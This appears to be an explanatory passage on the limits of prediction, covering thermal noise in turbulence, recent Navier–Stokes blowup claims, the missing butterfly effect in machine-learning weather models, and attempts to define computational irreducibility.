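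In the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, further reducing errors that are already smaller than the smallest eddies barely lengthens a forecast. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, take typical eddies there to be 1 km across with a velocity of 3.42 metres per second, so they turn over in about five minutes. The Reynolds number Re, which compares the stirring of a flow with its viscosity, is about 230 million. From their figures, the smallest eddies are about half a millimetre wide and turn over in a fiftieth of a second, faster than the largest by a factor of √Re, or about 15,000. Errors smaller than these eddies grow at roughly the rate the eddies turn over, so a tenfold better measurement lengthens the forecast by only a fraction of a second. Lengthening it by one turnover time of the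 largest eddies, about five minutes, would require reducing the error by a factor of about e^15,000, a number with more than 6,500 digits.

Air can't be measured that well even in principle, because its molecules move at random. Bandak and colleagues asked whether this thermal noise alone could make large eddies unpredictable. Its direct effect is so small that engineers routinely ignore it. In the equations of fluid motion, scaled to the size and speed of the largest eddies, the noise term has a strength of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. But the group estimates that a disturbance would have to be far weaker, roughly e^(−15,000), to leave the large eddies unaffected.

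No computer can fully simulate air at such Reynolds numbers, so the group used a shell model, which represents all the eddies of one size by a single number and links each size to its nearest neighbours. Each size is half the one above it, so about 21 sizes cover the range from 1 km to half a millimetre. The group ran the model many times from an identical starting state, varying only the thermal noise.

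At first the runs differed by tiny amounts. The smallest eddies then became chaotic, followed by progressively larger ones, as Lorenz had described. Eddies larger than about 10 cm became unpredictable after 3.4 turnover times, not far from Lorenz's 2.7. That is about two seconds for a 10 cm eddy and about 17 minutes for a 1 km eddy. Without noise, all runs gave the same outcome.

The outcomes settled into a definite probability distribution as the Reynolds number rose, and the distribution was the same for two kinds of noise. Bandak and colleagues call this spontaneous stochasticity. A chaotic system can be predicted for longer and longer as its noise shrinks to zero, but in a spontaneously stochastic one the large eddies remain random at a fixed time, even in the limit of zero noise and zero viscosity. Lorenz anticipated this in 1969, when he called some deterministic fluids "observationally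 indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* also supports his conclusion that the prediction horizon for the large eddies does not depend on the Reynolds number, though it finds his account of how errors grow before that horizon too rough.

The main weakness of the thermal-noise result is that it comes from a shell model, which represents motions of different sizes but not their positions in space. Bandak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether spontaneous stochasticity occurs in real fluids. Simulations that include both thermal noise and the fluid's spatial structure have reached Reynolds numbers of about 500, or 2,000 for supersonic flow. In one, noise affected the large scales, but the Reynolds number was too low to show the statistics settling down. Experiments on flow past grids and cylinders support one premise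 of the result, that the rate at which turbulence dissipates energy stays the same as viscosity becomes less important.

Researchers could test the central claim in a laboratory by starting the same flow many times, adding small disturbances of different strengths and timing how long the large eddies take to diverge. In ordinary chaos, each tenfold reduction in the disturbance should delay the divergence by the same additional amount. If the turbulence is spontaneously stochastic, the delay should stop growing once the disturbances are small enough and the Reynolds number is high enough. It would be hard to show that molecules are the trigger, though, because vibrations and uneven heating in any real tank are much larger than thermal noise.

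The exact source of the first errors matters little for weather forecasts, because thermal noise alone would make kilometre-wide eddies unpredictable within about 17 minutes. The twin experiments start from errors of roughly that size, so if they are right, near-perfect data would allow forecasts about two and a half weeks ahead in the mid-latitudes and roughly three weeks ahead in the tropics.

### What the Navier–Stokes problem has to do with it

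Weather models solve versions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to a fluid treated as a continuous substance rather than as individual molecules. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could determine whether a three-dimensional flow of constant density that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or its velocity can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup.

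*Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* suggests that anyone who proves or disproves a finite horizon for these equations should send the solution to the Clay Institute. The two questions are related but not the same. Let w(t) be the typical difference in velocity between the real flow and the forecast at time t, and let G(t) be the steepest velocity gradient anywhere in the flow. If the same forces act on both, then

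w(T) ≤ w(0) exp(∫G dt), with the integral taken from 0 to T

As long as the flow is smooth, the integral is finite, and the forecaster can reach any accuracy at any date by making w(0) small enough. In the strict sense, a smooth flow therefore has no finite horizon. But with gradients of about 50 per second, which are typical near the ground, the exponent for a five-minute forecast is about 15,000, the same as before, so guaranteeing accuracy would require an impractically small w(0). If the flow blows up, the integral becomes infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

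On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found a proof of blowup. The claim is that a fluid initially at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. The flow is a vortex that spirals inward, shrinking and stretching as it speeds up. The result covers statements C and D of the four in the official problem, which allow an outside force. Statements A and B, which have no outside force, remained open, as *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes. OpenAI did not claim the prize.

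OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. No referee had independently verified the proof by 12 September. In November, Lei and Ren (2026), mathematicians at Fudan University, finished a two-part exposition of the argument in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* and claimed no original contribution. An exposition by outside experts makes a serious error less likely but does not replace formal review. The Clay Institute's prize rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*.

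On 20 November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, posted a paper making a stronger claim, that blowup can happen with no outside force. Shortly afterwards, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reported that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the computer-checked statement matched the real problem, and that the proof depended on a numerical certificate the team had not yet released.

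Even if both claims hold, they change little for weather. OpenAI's flow needs a specially designed force. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) proved in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* that in any construction with the same main features, the force can't vanish near the point of blowup or be real-analytic there (described by a power series around every point). They did not claim to have verified OpenAI's proof.

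*Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) starts from OpenAI's solution and shows that close to the force on any smooth flow there is another force that makes it blow up. This doesn't bring blowup as close to ordinary flows as it may seem, because the change in force can be colossal. The proof shrinks the blowup to fit into a tiny region, and reducing its width by a factor of s makes the force there s³ times stronger and its duration s² times shorter. The paper's measure of distance counts this as a small change.

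Air would also stop behaving like a Navier–Stokes fluid before its speed became infinite. OpenAI says that a real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, and that one would then have to track each particle. A blowup does not by itself set a forecast horizon. In OpenAI's flow, the velocity becomes infinite at a single point and approaches a definite value everywhere else. Prediction would fail in principle only if the equations allowed more than one continuation after the blowup, and the proof does not address whether they do.

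The Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, are more relevant to the multi-scale butterfly effect because spontaneous stochasticity appears in flows as viscosity approaches zero. Bandak and colleagues had to start their model from a state that was already rough at every scale, since a smooth one would first have had to develop a singularity on its own. OpenAI says that its agents also proved that an unforced Euler flow can develop one. Weather forecasts don't depend on a singularity forming, because the air is already turbulent when the forecast starts.

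## Have machine-learning weather models moved that limit?

The estimates of two to three weeks come from programs that solve the equations of the atmosphere. Meteorologists now also have neural networks that contain none of those equations and forecast the weather from patterns in past weather. The networks certainly need less computing power to make a forecast, and there is strong evidence that their forecasts are better up to about ten days ahead. Some researchers also take their success as a sign that the atmosphere is predictable for much longer than two to three weeks, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

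### How the models work

A machine-learning weather model is a function that turns the state of the atmosphere at one time into the state a few hours later:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

N is a neural network, a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, and the step Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds each output back in as the next input. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps runs the network 40 times.

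Developers train machine-learning weather models on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made by fitting a physical model to historical observations. Most use ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes in two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. In its smaller version, each state consists of the wind, temperature, humidity and pressure pattern at 13 levels on a one-degree grid. A training algorithm compares the prediction with the reanalysis and adjusts the network's 36.7 million parameters to reduce the squared error.

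Huawei's Pangu-Weather consists of four separate networks that advance the forecast by 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Selz and Craig (2023) explain in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that longer steps give better forecasts. The program therefore takes as many 24-hour steps as it can and uses the other networks only to fill in the hours between.

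A network trained on squared error can forecast weather that will not happen. Suppose a storm is equally likely to drop 100 mm of rain on a town or to miss it. A forecast of either 100 mm or 0 has an expected squared error of 5,000, while a forecast of 50 mm has one of 2,500, so a well-trained network forecasts 50 mm.

Newer models avoid this by producing an ensemble forecast, many forecasts that together represent a probability distribution. ECMWF trains the ensemble version of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) on the continuous ranked probability score:

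CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the observed value, X and X′ are two forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble, E means the average, and a lower score is better. If half the forecasts give 100 mm and half give 0, the score is 50 − 25 = 25 whether 100 mm or nothing falls. If they all give 50 mm, the score is 50 in either case. Google DeepMind's GenCast produces its ensemble differently, by turning random noise into plausible states of the atmosphere.

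### Cheaper forecasts, and better ones up to ten days

Selz and Craig ran Pangu-Weather and ICON, a physics-based model, on the same kind of processor. A three-day experiment took 16 core-hours with Pangu-Weather, 2,900 with ICON at a similar resolution, and 1.3 million with ICON on a 2.5 km grid, which is fine enough to simulate thunderstorms directly. These figures exclude training, and machine-learning models still depend on physics-based systems for their training data and usually for the starting state of each forecast.

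In 2023, GraphCast beat ECMWF's best physics-based forecasts on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute, according to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026). *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) summarises later comparisons in which machine-learning models outperformed the best physics-based ones up to ten days ahead, on both average error and the probability score above.

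Forecasting centres have adopted machine-learning models. ECMWF runs AIFS, and *AICON* (2026) describes another global model in operational use. *WP-MIP* (2026) sets out an international project to compare machine-learning, physics-based and hybrid models.

Machine-learning models have mostly improved accuracy at lead times that physics-based forecasts already covered. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), Pangu-Weather's score for the pressure pattern at 500 hectopascals fell to 0.6, the usual threshold for a useful forecast, after 9.3 days. That is close to the ten days of the best physics-based forecasts, although the figures come from different tests. No machine-learning model has made useful daily forecasts three or four weeks ahead without information from the future.

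### Starting states chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim supplied that information deliberately. They asked whether there was any starting state from which GraphCast would have forecast the weather of 2020 correctly for weeks, and searched for one in the following way:

1. Run GraphCast for two days from the ERA5 state for the chosen date.
2. Measure the error L against what actually happened, at every six-hour step.
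3. Work backwards through the network with the chain rule to find how L would change if each number in the starting state changed slightly.
4. Move the starting state x a little in the direction that reduces the error, x ← x − η ∂L/∂x, where η sets the size of the move.
5. Repeat up to 100 times, then lengthen the forecast by three days and start again from the improved state.

They did this for 732 start times, two for every day of the year, and extended the forecasts to 14 days. The error at day 10 fell by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. They extended the forecasts for 61 of the dates to 32 days, which took about four hours of computing per date. These forecasts of the 500-hectopascal pattern scored 0.6 or more for 27.5 days and remained measurably better than the unadjusted forecasts for 33 days.

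The longer runs needed calculations with about 16 digits instead of 7. GraphCast is chaotic, and the difference between two forecasts from nearly identical states doubles about once a day. At that rate, a rounding error in the seventh digit grows to full size in a little over three weeks, so the search cannot control a 32-day forecast with 7-digit numbers.

The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in a reanalysis. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Other evidence suggests that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. But adding the average adjustment alone to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent, so a constant bias in ERA5 or GraphCast explains little of the gain. Most of it came from changes specific to each date.

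Vonich and Hakim then started Pangu-Weather from the same 732 states. If the adjustments had only corrected the starting data, Pangu-Weather should have benefited about as much as GraphCast. Its error fell by at most 21 per cent, at day 4, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. The test somewhat disadvantaged Pangu-Weather, which uses only one of GraphCast's two input states, has no input for vertical wind and works on a finer grid. Even so, the gap suggests that a large part of each adjustment compensated for GraphCast's errors. In an earlier study of a single event, the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, the two models' ten-day forecasts had improved about equally.

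Two other checks came out better. In twelve cases, the method worked just as well with a reanalysis other than ERA5, so the gain doesn't depend on judging GraphCast against its training data. For most variables, the forecasts' highs and lows also stayed about as strong as the real ones, so the forecasts didn't score well merely by being smooth.

### What does a good starting state prove?

Nobody could have issued these forecasts, because finding the starting state for 1 January required knowing the weather for the rest of the month. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and call their result an existence proof. But they argue that if small-scale errors inevitably ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should give a good four-week forecast. They think the most natural explanation is that errors in small eddies affect large weather systems only weakly.

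The logistic map shows why this does not follow. Every possible sequence of Hs (population above one half) and Ts comes from some starting population. So you could toss a coin 50 times and then find a starting population from which the map reproduces all 50 tosses. The "forecast" from that population would be perfect for 50 years, but the 51st toss would be as uncertain as ever.

GraphCast cannot match an arbitrary sequence of weather maps in this way, since the adjustable starting data are only 1.6 per cent of the data in a 32-day forecast. It succeeds because its rule for large weather systems is close to the real one. But the same difficulty remains in a weaker form. Suppose the real atmosphere follows GraphCast's rule, except that small eddies push the large systems slightly and unpredictably at every step. A single small change to the starting state can imitate all these pushes, as it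 can imitate the rounding errors in a shadow orbit. A search that uses the later weather can find this change even if the pushes were completely random. So a long forecast chosen with hindsight is compatible with a two-week limit on forecasts made without it.

It is more informative to measure how long the forecasts lasted after the last weather used to adjust them. The 732 forecasts were adjusted using 14 days of later weather. After day 14, their errors grew as fast as those of ordinary forecasts and caught up with them near day 30, about 16 days later. A good forecast issued on day 14 would last roughly as long. In the 61 longer cases, the 27.5 days of useful skill fall within the 32 days used for the adjustment.

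*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) offers another interpretation, that the two-week limit applies to the full state of the atmosphere and the adjusted forecasts last longer because they depend on slowly changing planetary patterns. This is plausible, since GraphCast's one-degree grid excludes thunderstorms and the longest-lasting skill was in the large-scale pressure pattern. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Kieu, 2024) summarizes earlier work that gives a range of only one to two days for the rain from individual storm systems. But if planetary patterns are predictable for a month, they should also give long forecasts without hindsight, and they have not.

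Vonich and Hakim also considered whether their method exploits quirks of the network, in the way that tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mistake one object for another. They think this is unlikely because the adjustments have a physically sensible average pattern and ten times more searching hardly improved the forecasts. A good test, which they suggest, would be to run the adjusted states in a physics-based model. If the states are closer to the truth, forecasts from a model with entirely different errors should improve by nearly as much.

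### The missing butterfly effect

Selz and Craig tested whether Pangu-Weather has the multi-scale butterfly effect, on which the finite forecast horizon depends. They reduced the uncertainty in ECMWF's starting data for 26 June 2021 a thousandfold and ran several forecasts that differed only by these tiny amounts. They used the variance of the winds across forecasts to measure how far the forecasts diverged. In ICON this variance rose by about five orders of magnitude within 12 hours, mostly where thunderstorms amplified the differences. In Pangu-Weather it rose only 3.1-fold in three days, almost the same factor as with errors of today's size, and by then it was about 100,000 times too small.

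Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, extended the test to six machine-learning models. They ran each model for 45 days with ten sizes of starting error, from today's level down to a thousandth of it. They counted a forecast as lost when the variance of the winds reached a quarter of its final level. If a model has an intrinsic limit, the time until a forecast is lost should stop increasing as the starting errors shrink. In the table below, FourCastNet is from Nvidia, Aurora is from Microsoft, and NeuralGCM is from Google. NeuralGCM uses physical equations for large motions and a neural network for the rest.

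| Model | Processor | Apparent limit |
|---|---|---|
| ICON (physics-based) | ordinary | 12–13 days |
| GraphCast | graphics | about 15 days |
| GraphCast | ordinary | about 17 days |
| NeuralGCM | graphics | about 17 days |
| NeuralGCM | ordinary | none |
| FourCastNet | graphics | slight levelling-off, significance unclear |
| FourCastNet | ordinary | none |
| GenCast | graphics | slight levelling-off, significance unclear |
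| Pangu-Weather | either | none |
| Aurora | graphics | none |

The apparent limit in NeuralGCM and FourCastNet disappeared when the same network ran on a different processor, which no property of the atmosphere could cause. Graphics processors do these calculations with fewer digits, and the rounding errors were larger than the starting errors that Selz and Craig had introduced. The differences between forecasts also appeared as evenly spread noise, whereas in ICON they were concentrated in areas of rain.

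Selz and Craig attribute this result to the training data. Reanalyses are about as far from the real weather as the starting conditions of today's forecasts, and that error is a thousand times larger than the differences between starting states in their test. The data therefore contain no examples of how two almost identical states develop. A network trained to minimise average error on such data should give similar forecasts for similar states.

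Vonich and Hakim accept that small errors do not grow rapidly in GraphCast, but suggest that this may not be a defect and that the atmosphere may be governed mainly by its large scales. However, slow error growth in a model is poor evidence of the atmosphere's predictability. A program that always forecasts the average for the date gives the same forecast from any starting state, so its errors never grow, yet it is useless for forecasting.

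A more direct test is to train networks on a simulated atmosphere whose error growth is already known. Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with PlaSim, a simplified physics-based model of the global atmosphere. Tiny errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two in PlaSim, but not in networks trained on its output. A network can therefore lack the butterfly effect even when the system it imitates has it, so the effect's absence from GraphCast is weak evidence that the real atmosphere lacks it. ICON could be wrong about the atmosphere too, but it at least represents the thunderstorms and gravity waves through which small errors are thought to spread.

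Chen and colleagues examined whether ensemble models do better, using 50 forecasts each from AIFS, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and an ensemble version of NeuralGCM. Uncertainty moved towards larger scales over time in all four, as it should. But at scales of about 400 km, the differences between NeuralGCM's forecasts started more than ten times smaller than in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and failed to grow to the expected level. The other three models' forecasts already differed by that much at the start, so the differences had little room to grow. The test supports Selz and Craig's finding only weakly, because it used a single start date and only NeuralGCM began with small enough differences to be informative.

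For now, this deficiency hardly matters to daily forecasting. According to Selz and Craig, rapid error growth from small scales begins to dominate only when errors in a forecast's starting conditions fall to about 10 to 20 per cent of their current size. At today's level, errors grow mainly in large weather systems, and the networks reproduce that growth fairly well. Selz and Craig allow for exceptions, such as heavy thunderstorms over North America or tropical cyclones that move into the mid-latitudes, which can already spoil forecasts downstream.

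### Networks that predict the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to give yesterday's weather from today's, using the same architecture and ERA5 data as a forecast model but with the inputs and outputs swapped. Its reconstructions kept a score of 0.6 or more for 6.5 days into the past, while the forecast model kept that score for 9.1 days into the future.

It should not have worked nearly so well, because the atmosphere is dissipative, and friction and mixing continually destroy small differences. When heat spreads through air, for example, conduction shrinks a temperature ripple of wavenumber k by a factor of e^(−κk²t) in a time t, where κ is a constant. Running the equation backwards multiplies the ripple by e^(+κk²t) instead. Any small error then grows exponentially, and the finest ripples grow fastest because the growth rate is proportional to k². Reversed simulations of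 physical models do blow up in this way.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose that coarse-graining explains both the missing butterfly effect and the successful predictions of the past. ERA5 has a grid of about 31 km and omits many variables, and most networks use it only at intervals of 6 to 24 hours. Errors grow fastest and dissipation is strongest in small, fast motions. Data without these motions describe a smoother, slower system, where errors grow slowly and changes are easier to reverse.

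They tested this on the two-scale Lorenz-96 system, a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables representing large weather systems and 256 fast ones representing small eddies. Its exact equations are known, so they could choose how much of the system each network was given. They trained networks on either the slow variables alone or all the variables, with time steps 1, 5 or 10 times as long as those of the exact simulation. With the slow variables and the longest step, the setup most like real weather models, forecasts were good, the past was predictable and small errors grew at a steady rate. With all the variables and the shortest step, small errors grew rapidly and backward runs blew up, as physics requires, but forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate.

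The Lyapunov exponents fit this account. In the full system, errors in the slow variables grow at the same rate as errors in the fast ones, because the fast variables drive them. The network trained on all the variables had about the right exponent, while the one trained on coarse data had an exponent about an eighth of the correct value.

Pangu-Weather allowed a similar test without further training, because its four networks use different time steps. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one continuously, the useful forecast range fell from 9.3 days with 24-hour steps to 2.0 days with one-hour steps. With shorter steps, small errors also began to grow faster than large ones, starting at small scales, much as they do in ICON.

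The drop to 2.0 days may have another cause, because the one-hour network must run 24 times to cover a day and each run adds its own error. Kieu had already found in a small model that a single long jump to the target date worked better than many short steps, and the butterfly effect was not needed to explain this. The one-hour Pangu-Weather network also produced more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains, a sign of artificial noise, and its errors did not always grow fastest where it rained. Hassanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge these problems and do not claim to have found the real butterfly effect in Pangu-Weather.

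The Lorenz-96 experiment is stronger because it separates the two causes. Networks trained only on the slow variables still showed slow error growth at the shortest time step, so the butterfly effect comes from giving the networks the fast variables, not from taking many short steps alone. The experiment also weakens Selz and Craig's explanation, since neither PlaSim nor Lorenz-96 involves a reanalysis with large errors. They also point out that training on average error blurs small differences, but this is not the main cause, because the Lorenz-96 networks trained on squared error still showed the butterfly effect when they had complete data.

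Training on coarse data can improve a forecast without making the atmosphere more predictable. A physics-based model on a fine grid simulates individual thunderstorms and gets many of them wrong, and those errors spread to the large weather systems. A network trained on coarse data avoids this source of error because it includes only the typical effect of thunderstorms on the large systems. Individual thunderstorms still affect the real weather, however. If two days had identical large systems but different thunderstorms, the weather that followed would eventually differ, but a network given only the large systems would produce the same forecast for both.

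### Unprecedented weather, and weeks three to six

Networks trained on 40 years of weather have few examples of the rarest events and none of the unprecedented ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list among the models' known failures "gray swans", which are physically possible events stronger than anything in the training data. They cite a 2026 comparison by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues in which physics-based models outperformed machine-learning ones on record-breaking extremes. Similar events in other regions can sometimes make up for a lack of local examples, and in one study that Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite, they helped a model forecast the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024. There are no such examples for a storm stronger than any on Earth in the training period.

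Machine-learning forecasts of extreme heat may be improving. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that machine-learning ensembles now do better than physics-based models on record-breaking heat. If so, part of the earlier failure probably came from training on squared error, which weakens the extremes in a forecast even when the network has learned how they develop. The comparison also depends on which cases researchers choose. Scoring forecasts only on days when a record fell rewards a model that predicts records too often, because its false alarms never count. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) addresses this problem.

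Forecasts for three to six weeks ahead give the odds that a week will be warmer or wetter than usual, rather than each day's weather, and rely on things that change slowly, such as sea temperature. Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe early machine-learning results at this range as promising, but they question whether networks that lack the butterfly effect can give reliable odds, because such forecasts depend on the ensemble spreading at the right rate. If it spreads too slowly, a 60 per cent chance of a wet week may come out as 90 per cent. GraphCast's simulated weather also becomes too vigorous after 25 to 30 days, and the model can become unstable beyond about 45 days.

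## What would it mean for a process to have no shortcut, and has that been proved of any?

Machine-learning weather models need far less computation than the simulations they learn from, but their results are only approximate. Wolfram's idea of irreducibility is about exact results. In a 1985 paper, and again in *A New Kind of Science*, he conjectured that for most systems the only way to find the state after n steps is to work through all n of them. The conjecture is too imprecise to prove or refute, and other researchers needed several attempts to make it more precise. They usually use cellular automata as test cases.

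### Rules with a known shortcut

Start Rule 158 from a single 1, and its next five rows are these:

```
row 1    111
row 2    11101
row 3    1110011
row 4    111011101
row 5    11100110011
```

Every even row n consists of n/2 copies of 1110, then a single 1. Every odd row n is 111 followed by (n−1)/2 copies of 0011. The pattern never breaks, because the rule turns a row of either form into a row of the other. Simulating a million rows takes about a trillion cell updates, but writing row one million directly takes only about two million symbols.

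Rule 90 has a more interesting shortcut. Each new cell is the sum of its left and right neighbours, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. After two steps, a cell is the sum of four starting values: those of the cells two places to its left and right, and its own counted twice. The two copies cancel, so two steps of Rule 90 equal one step in which each new cell is the sum of the cells two places to its left and right. By the same argument, four steps equal one step that uses the cells four places away, and so on for every power of two. A million is the sum of seven powers of two (524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64), so seven such jumps lead from any starting row to row one million.

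Mathematicians call rules of this kind additive. Rule 150, which adds up the left cell, the cell itself and the right cell, is another. As Wolfram (2019) notes in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Rule 30 differs from it by a single term:

Rule 150: left + cell + right

Rule 30: left + cell + right + (cell × right)

In Rule 150, started from a single 1, the cell next to the centre in the nth row (counting the starting row as the first) is 1 if n ends in an odd number of zeros in binary, and 0 otherwise. To find its value in the millionth row, you need to check at most the 20 binary digits of a million. In Rule 30 the product term prevents the cancellation that makes this possible. Nobody has found a comparable method for Rule 30, or for Rule 110 from an arbitrary starting row.

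### Saving work without skipping ahead

Programmers can still speed up rules like these. Influence travels at most one cell per tick, so the states of 20 neighbouring cells determine the states of the middle 10 five ticks later. A program can compute the result for each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible blocks of 20 cells and store it in a table. Each lookup then replaces 50 cell updates. Wider blocks save more updates per lookup, but the table doubles in size with every added cell. Blocks of 40 cells save 200 updates per lookup and need a table with about a trillion entries.

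In 1984 the American programmer Bill Gosper published a cleverer version, now known as HashLife, for the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton. His program stores only the blocks that occur and builds the results for large blocks from those for smaller ones. In a one-dimensional version, if a block is W cells wide, five lookups of blocks half as wide give the state of its middle half W/4 ticks later. If the pattern keeps repeating, simulating twice as many ticks takes only a few extra lookups, and HashLife can run orderly patterns for trillions of ticks. In a pattern as irregular as Rule 30's, nearly every large block is new, so the program has to calculate it and gains little more than it would from a plain table.

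The table of 20-cell blocks makes a simulation up to 50 times faster, but the program still passes through every fifth row, so this is not really what Wolfram means by a shortcut. A definition therefore has to ignore constant factors. Another reason to ignore them comes from the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on one or more tapes, which theorists use to measure work. Zwirn and Delahaye cite a theorem that any Turing machine that takes T(n) steps can be replaced by one that takes εT(n) + n steps, where ε can be as small as you like. The replacement packs many symbols into one, much as the lookup table packs many cells into one block.

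### Definitions that failed

A definition must also concern a single program that works for every n, because for any one n the fastest program just prints the answer.

Zwirn and Delahaye first considered Kolmogorov complexity, the length K(s) of the shortest program that outputs a string of symbols s. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the tosses themselves. Under a definition based on this measure, an automaton is irreducible if the complexity of row n always exceeds that of the number n by some fixed amount. The intuition is that the row contains a record of how many steps led to it. But Rule 254, which widens a block of 1s by a cell on each side, can pass this test. More fundamentally, "Run Rule 30 for n steps" is a short description of row n however long the run takes, so complexity is the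 wrong quantity to measure.

Logical depth, introduced by the physicist Charles Bennett, is the running time of the shortest program that produces a given string. A string is deep if it has a short description that takes a long time to unpack. A record of coin tosses is shallow, because its shortest program simply prints it. Zwirn and Delahaye tried calling an automaton irreducible if the depth of row n grows at least as fast as n². That fails for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the centre cell of Rule 30 is 1 in row n, because a program can always print a single digit quickly. The shortest program may also differ for each n, so the depth of each row is a poor guide to how hard it is to predict all of them with one method.

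A third attempt used speed alone, calling an automaton irreducible if no Turing machine that finds every row n does so in fewer than about n² steps. Zwirn and Delahaye rejected this too, because it ignores Wolfram's claim about the route a computation takes. A program might take as long as the simulation without producing anything like the earlier rows. This objection hardly matters to a forecaster, since a late forecast is useless whichever route the program took. But a definition that includes the route would also explain why no faster method exists.

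### Must every method follow nearly the same path?

Their final definition says what it means to follow nearly the same path. Let T(n) be the time that the fastest step-by-step simulation takes to reach row n, so the average time per row is T(n)/n. A machine M approximates the simulation if two things hold:

1. On its way to row n, M writes down data r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on in order, one item for each row.
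2. A second machine, P, can turn each item rᵢ into the exact row i in much less than the average time per row.

The automaton is irreducible if every machine that finds all its rows approximates the simulation in this sense.

Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no method for such an automaton is faster than simulation by more than a constant factor. Any machine M that finds row n passes, by definition, through near-copies of all the earlier rows. A modified version of M pauses at each near-copy, uses P to convert it into the exact row, writes that row down and carries on. This version is a full simulation, so it can't be faster than the fastest simulation. The conversions add very little time, so M can't be much faster either.

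The theorem follows almost directly from the definition. It is harder to show that any particular automaton meets the definition, because the proof must cover every possible machine, including those nobody has thought of.

The 2011 definition also had a flaw. Simulating an automaton like Rule 110 takes about n steps per row, so the definition required the conversion to take far fewer than n steps. But writing down a row of about n cells already takes about n steps, so no conversion could meet the requirement. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) relaxed the condition, allowing a conversion to take up to a constant multiple of the average time per row. It also separated two grades of irreducibility. Suppose f is irreducible for every n, and let g(n) equal 1 for even n and take the successive values of f for odd n. Half the values of g are trivial to find,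 but infinitely many still require the simulation. Zwirn therefore calls f "strongly" irreducible and g just irreducible.

The revised theory assumes that each function has a fastest program, up to constant factors. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. Zwirn replies that Blum's problems are artificial and that cellular automata don't behave this way. He is right about step-by-step simulation, where the number of cells to write sets a minimum running time. For methods that skip rows, the existence of a fastest one is an assumption.

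### Candidates, but no proof

In 2011 Zwirn and Delahaye listed six candidates for irreducibility: 2ⁿ written in decimal, the factorial n!, the nth prime number, the logistic map calculated with a limited number of digits, Rule 30 and Rule 110. Four of them look wrong:

- Repeated squaring gives 2ⁿ without most of the smaller powers, as Zwirn himself pointed out for 3ⁿ two years later.
- A program can find n! by multiplying the numbers in pairs, then the products in pairs, and so on, without producing any of the earlier factorials along the way.
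- Number theorists can count the primes below a given size without listing them, and this leads to the nth prime.
- The logistic map with a fixed number of digits has only finitely many states. It must eventually return to one of them and then repeat for ever, and from then on division with remainder gives any later value.

It is evidently hard to judge by eye whether a process has a shortcut. Zwirn later proposed other candidates for processes without one. In one example, he takes the first n Game of Life starting patterns on some list and counts how many still have live cells after n steps. He thinks the only way to find this number is to test each pattern. Counting primes once seemed to require testing each number too, but a shortcut exists. As *Explaining Emergence* acknowledges, nobody has proved that even one function is irreducible in this sense.

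### What complexity theory does prove

Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, includes proofs that some problems have no fast solution. The main one is the time hierarchy theorem, whose proof constructs such a problem. Given the text of a program n symbols long, the task is to run that program on its own text for n² steps and, if it answers yes or no in that time, give the opposite answer. No program that always finishes within n² steps can do this, because it would give the wrong answer on its own text. A program with slightly more time can, since the extra time covers the overhead of running another program and counting its steps. So some problems can be solved in about n² log² n steps but not in n².

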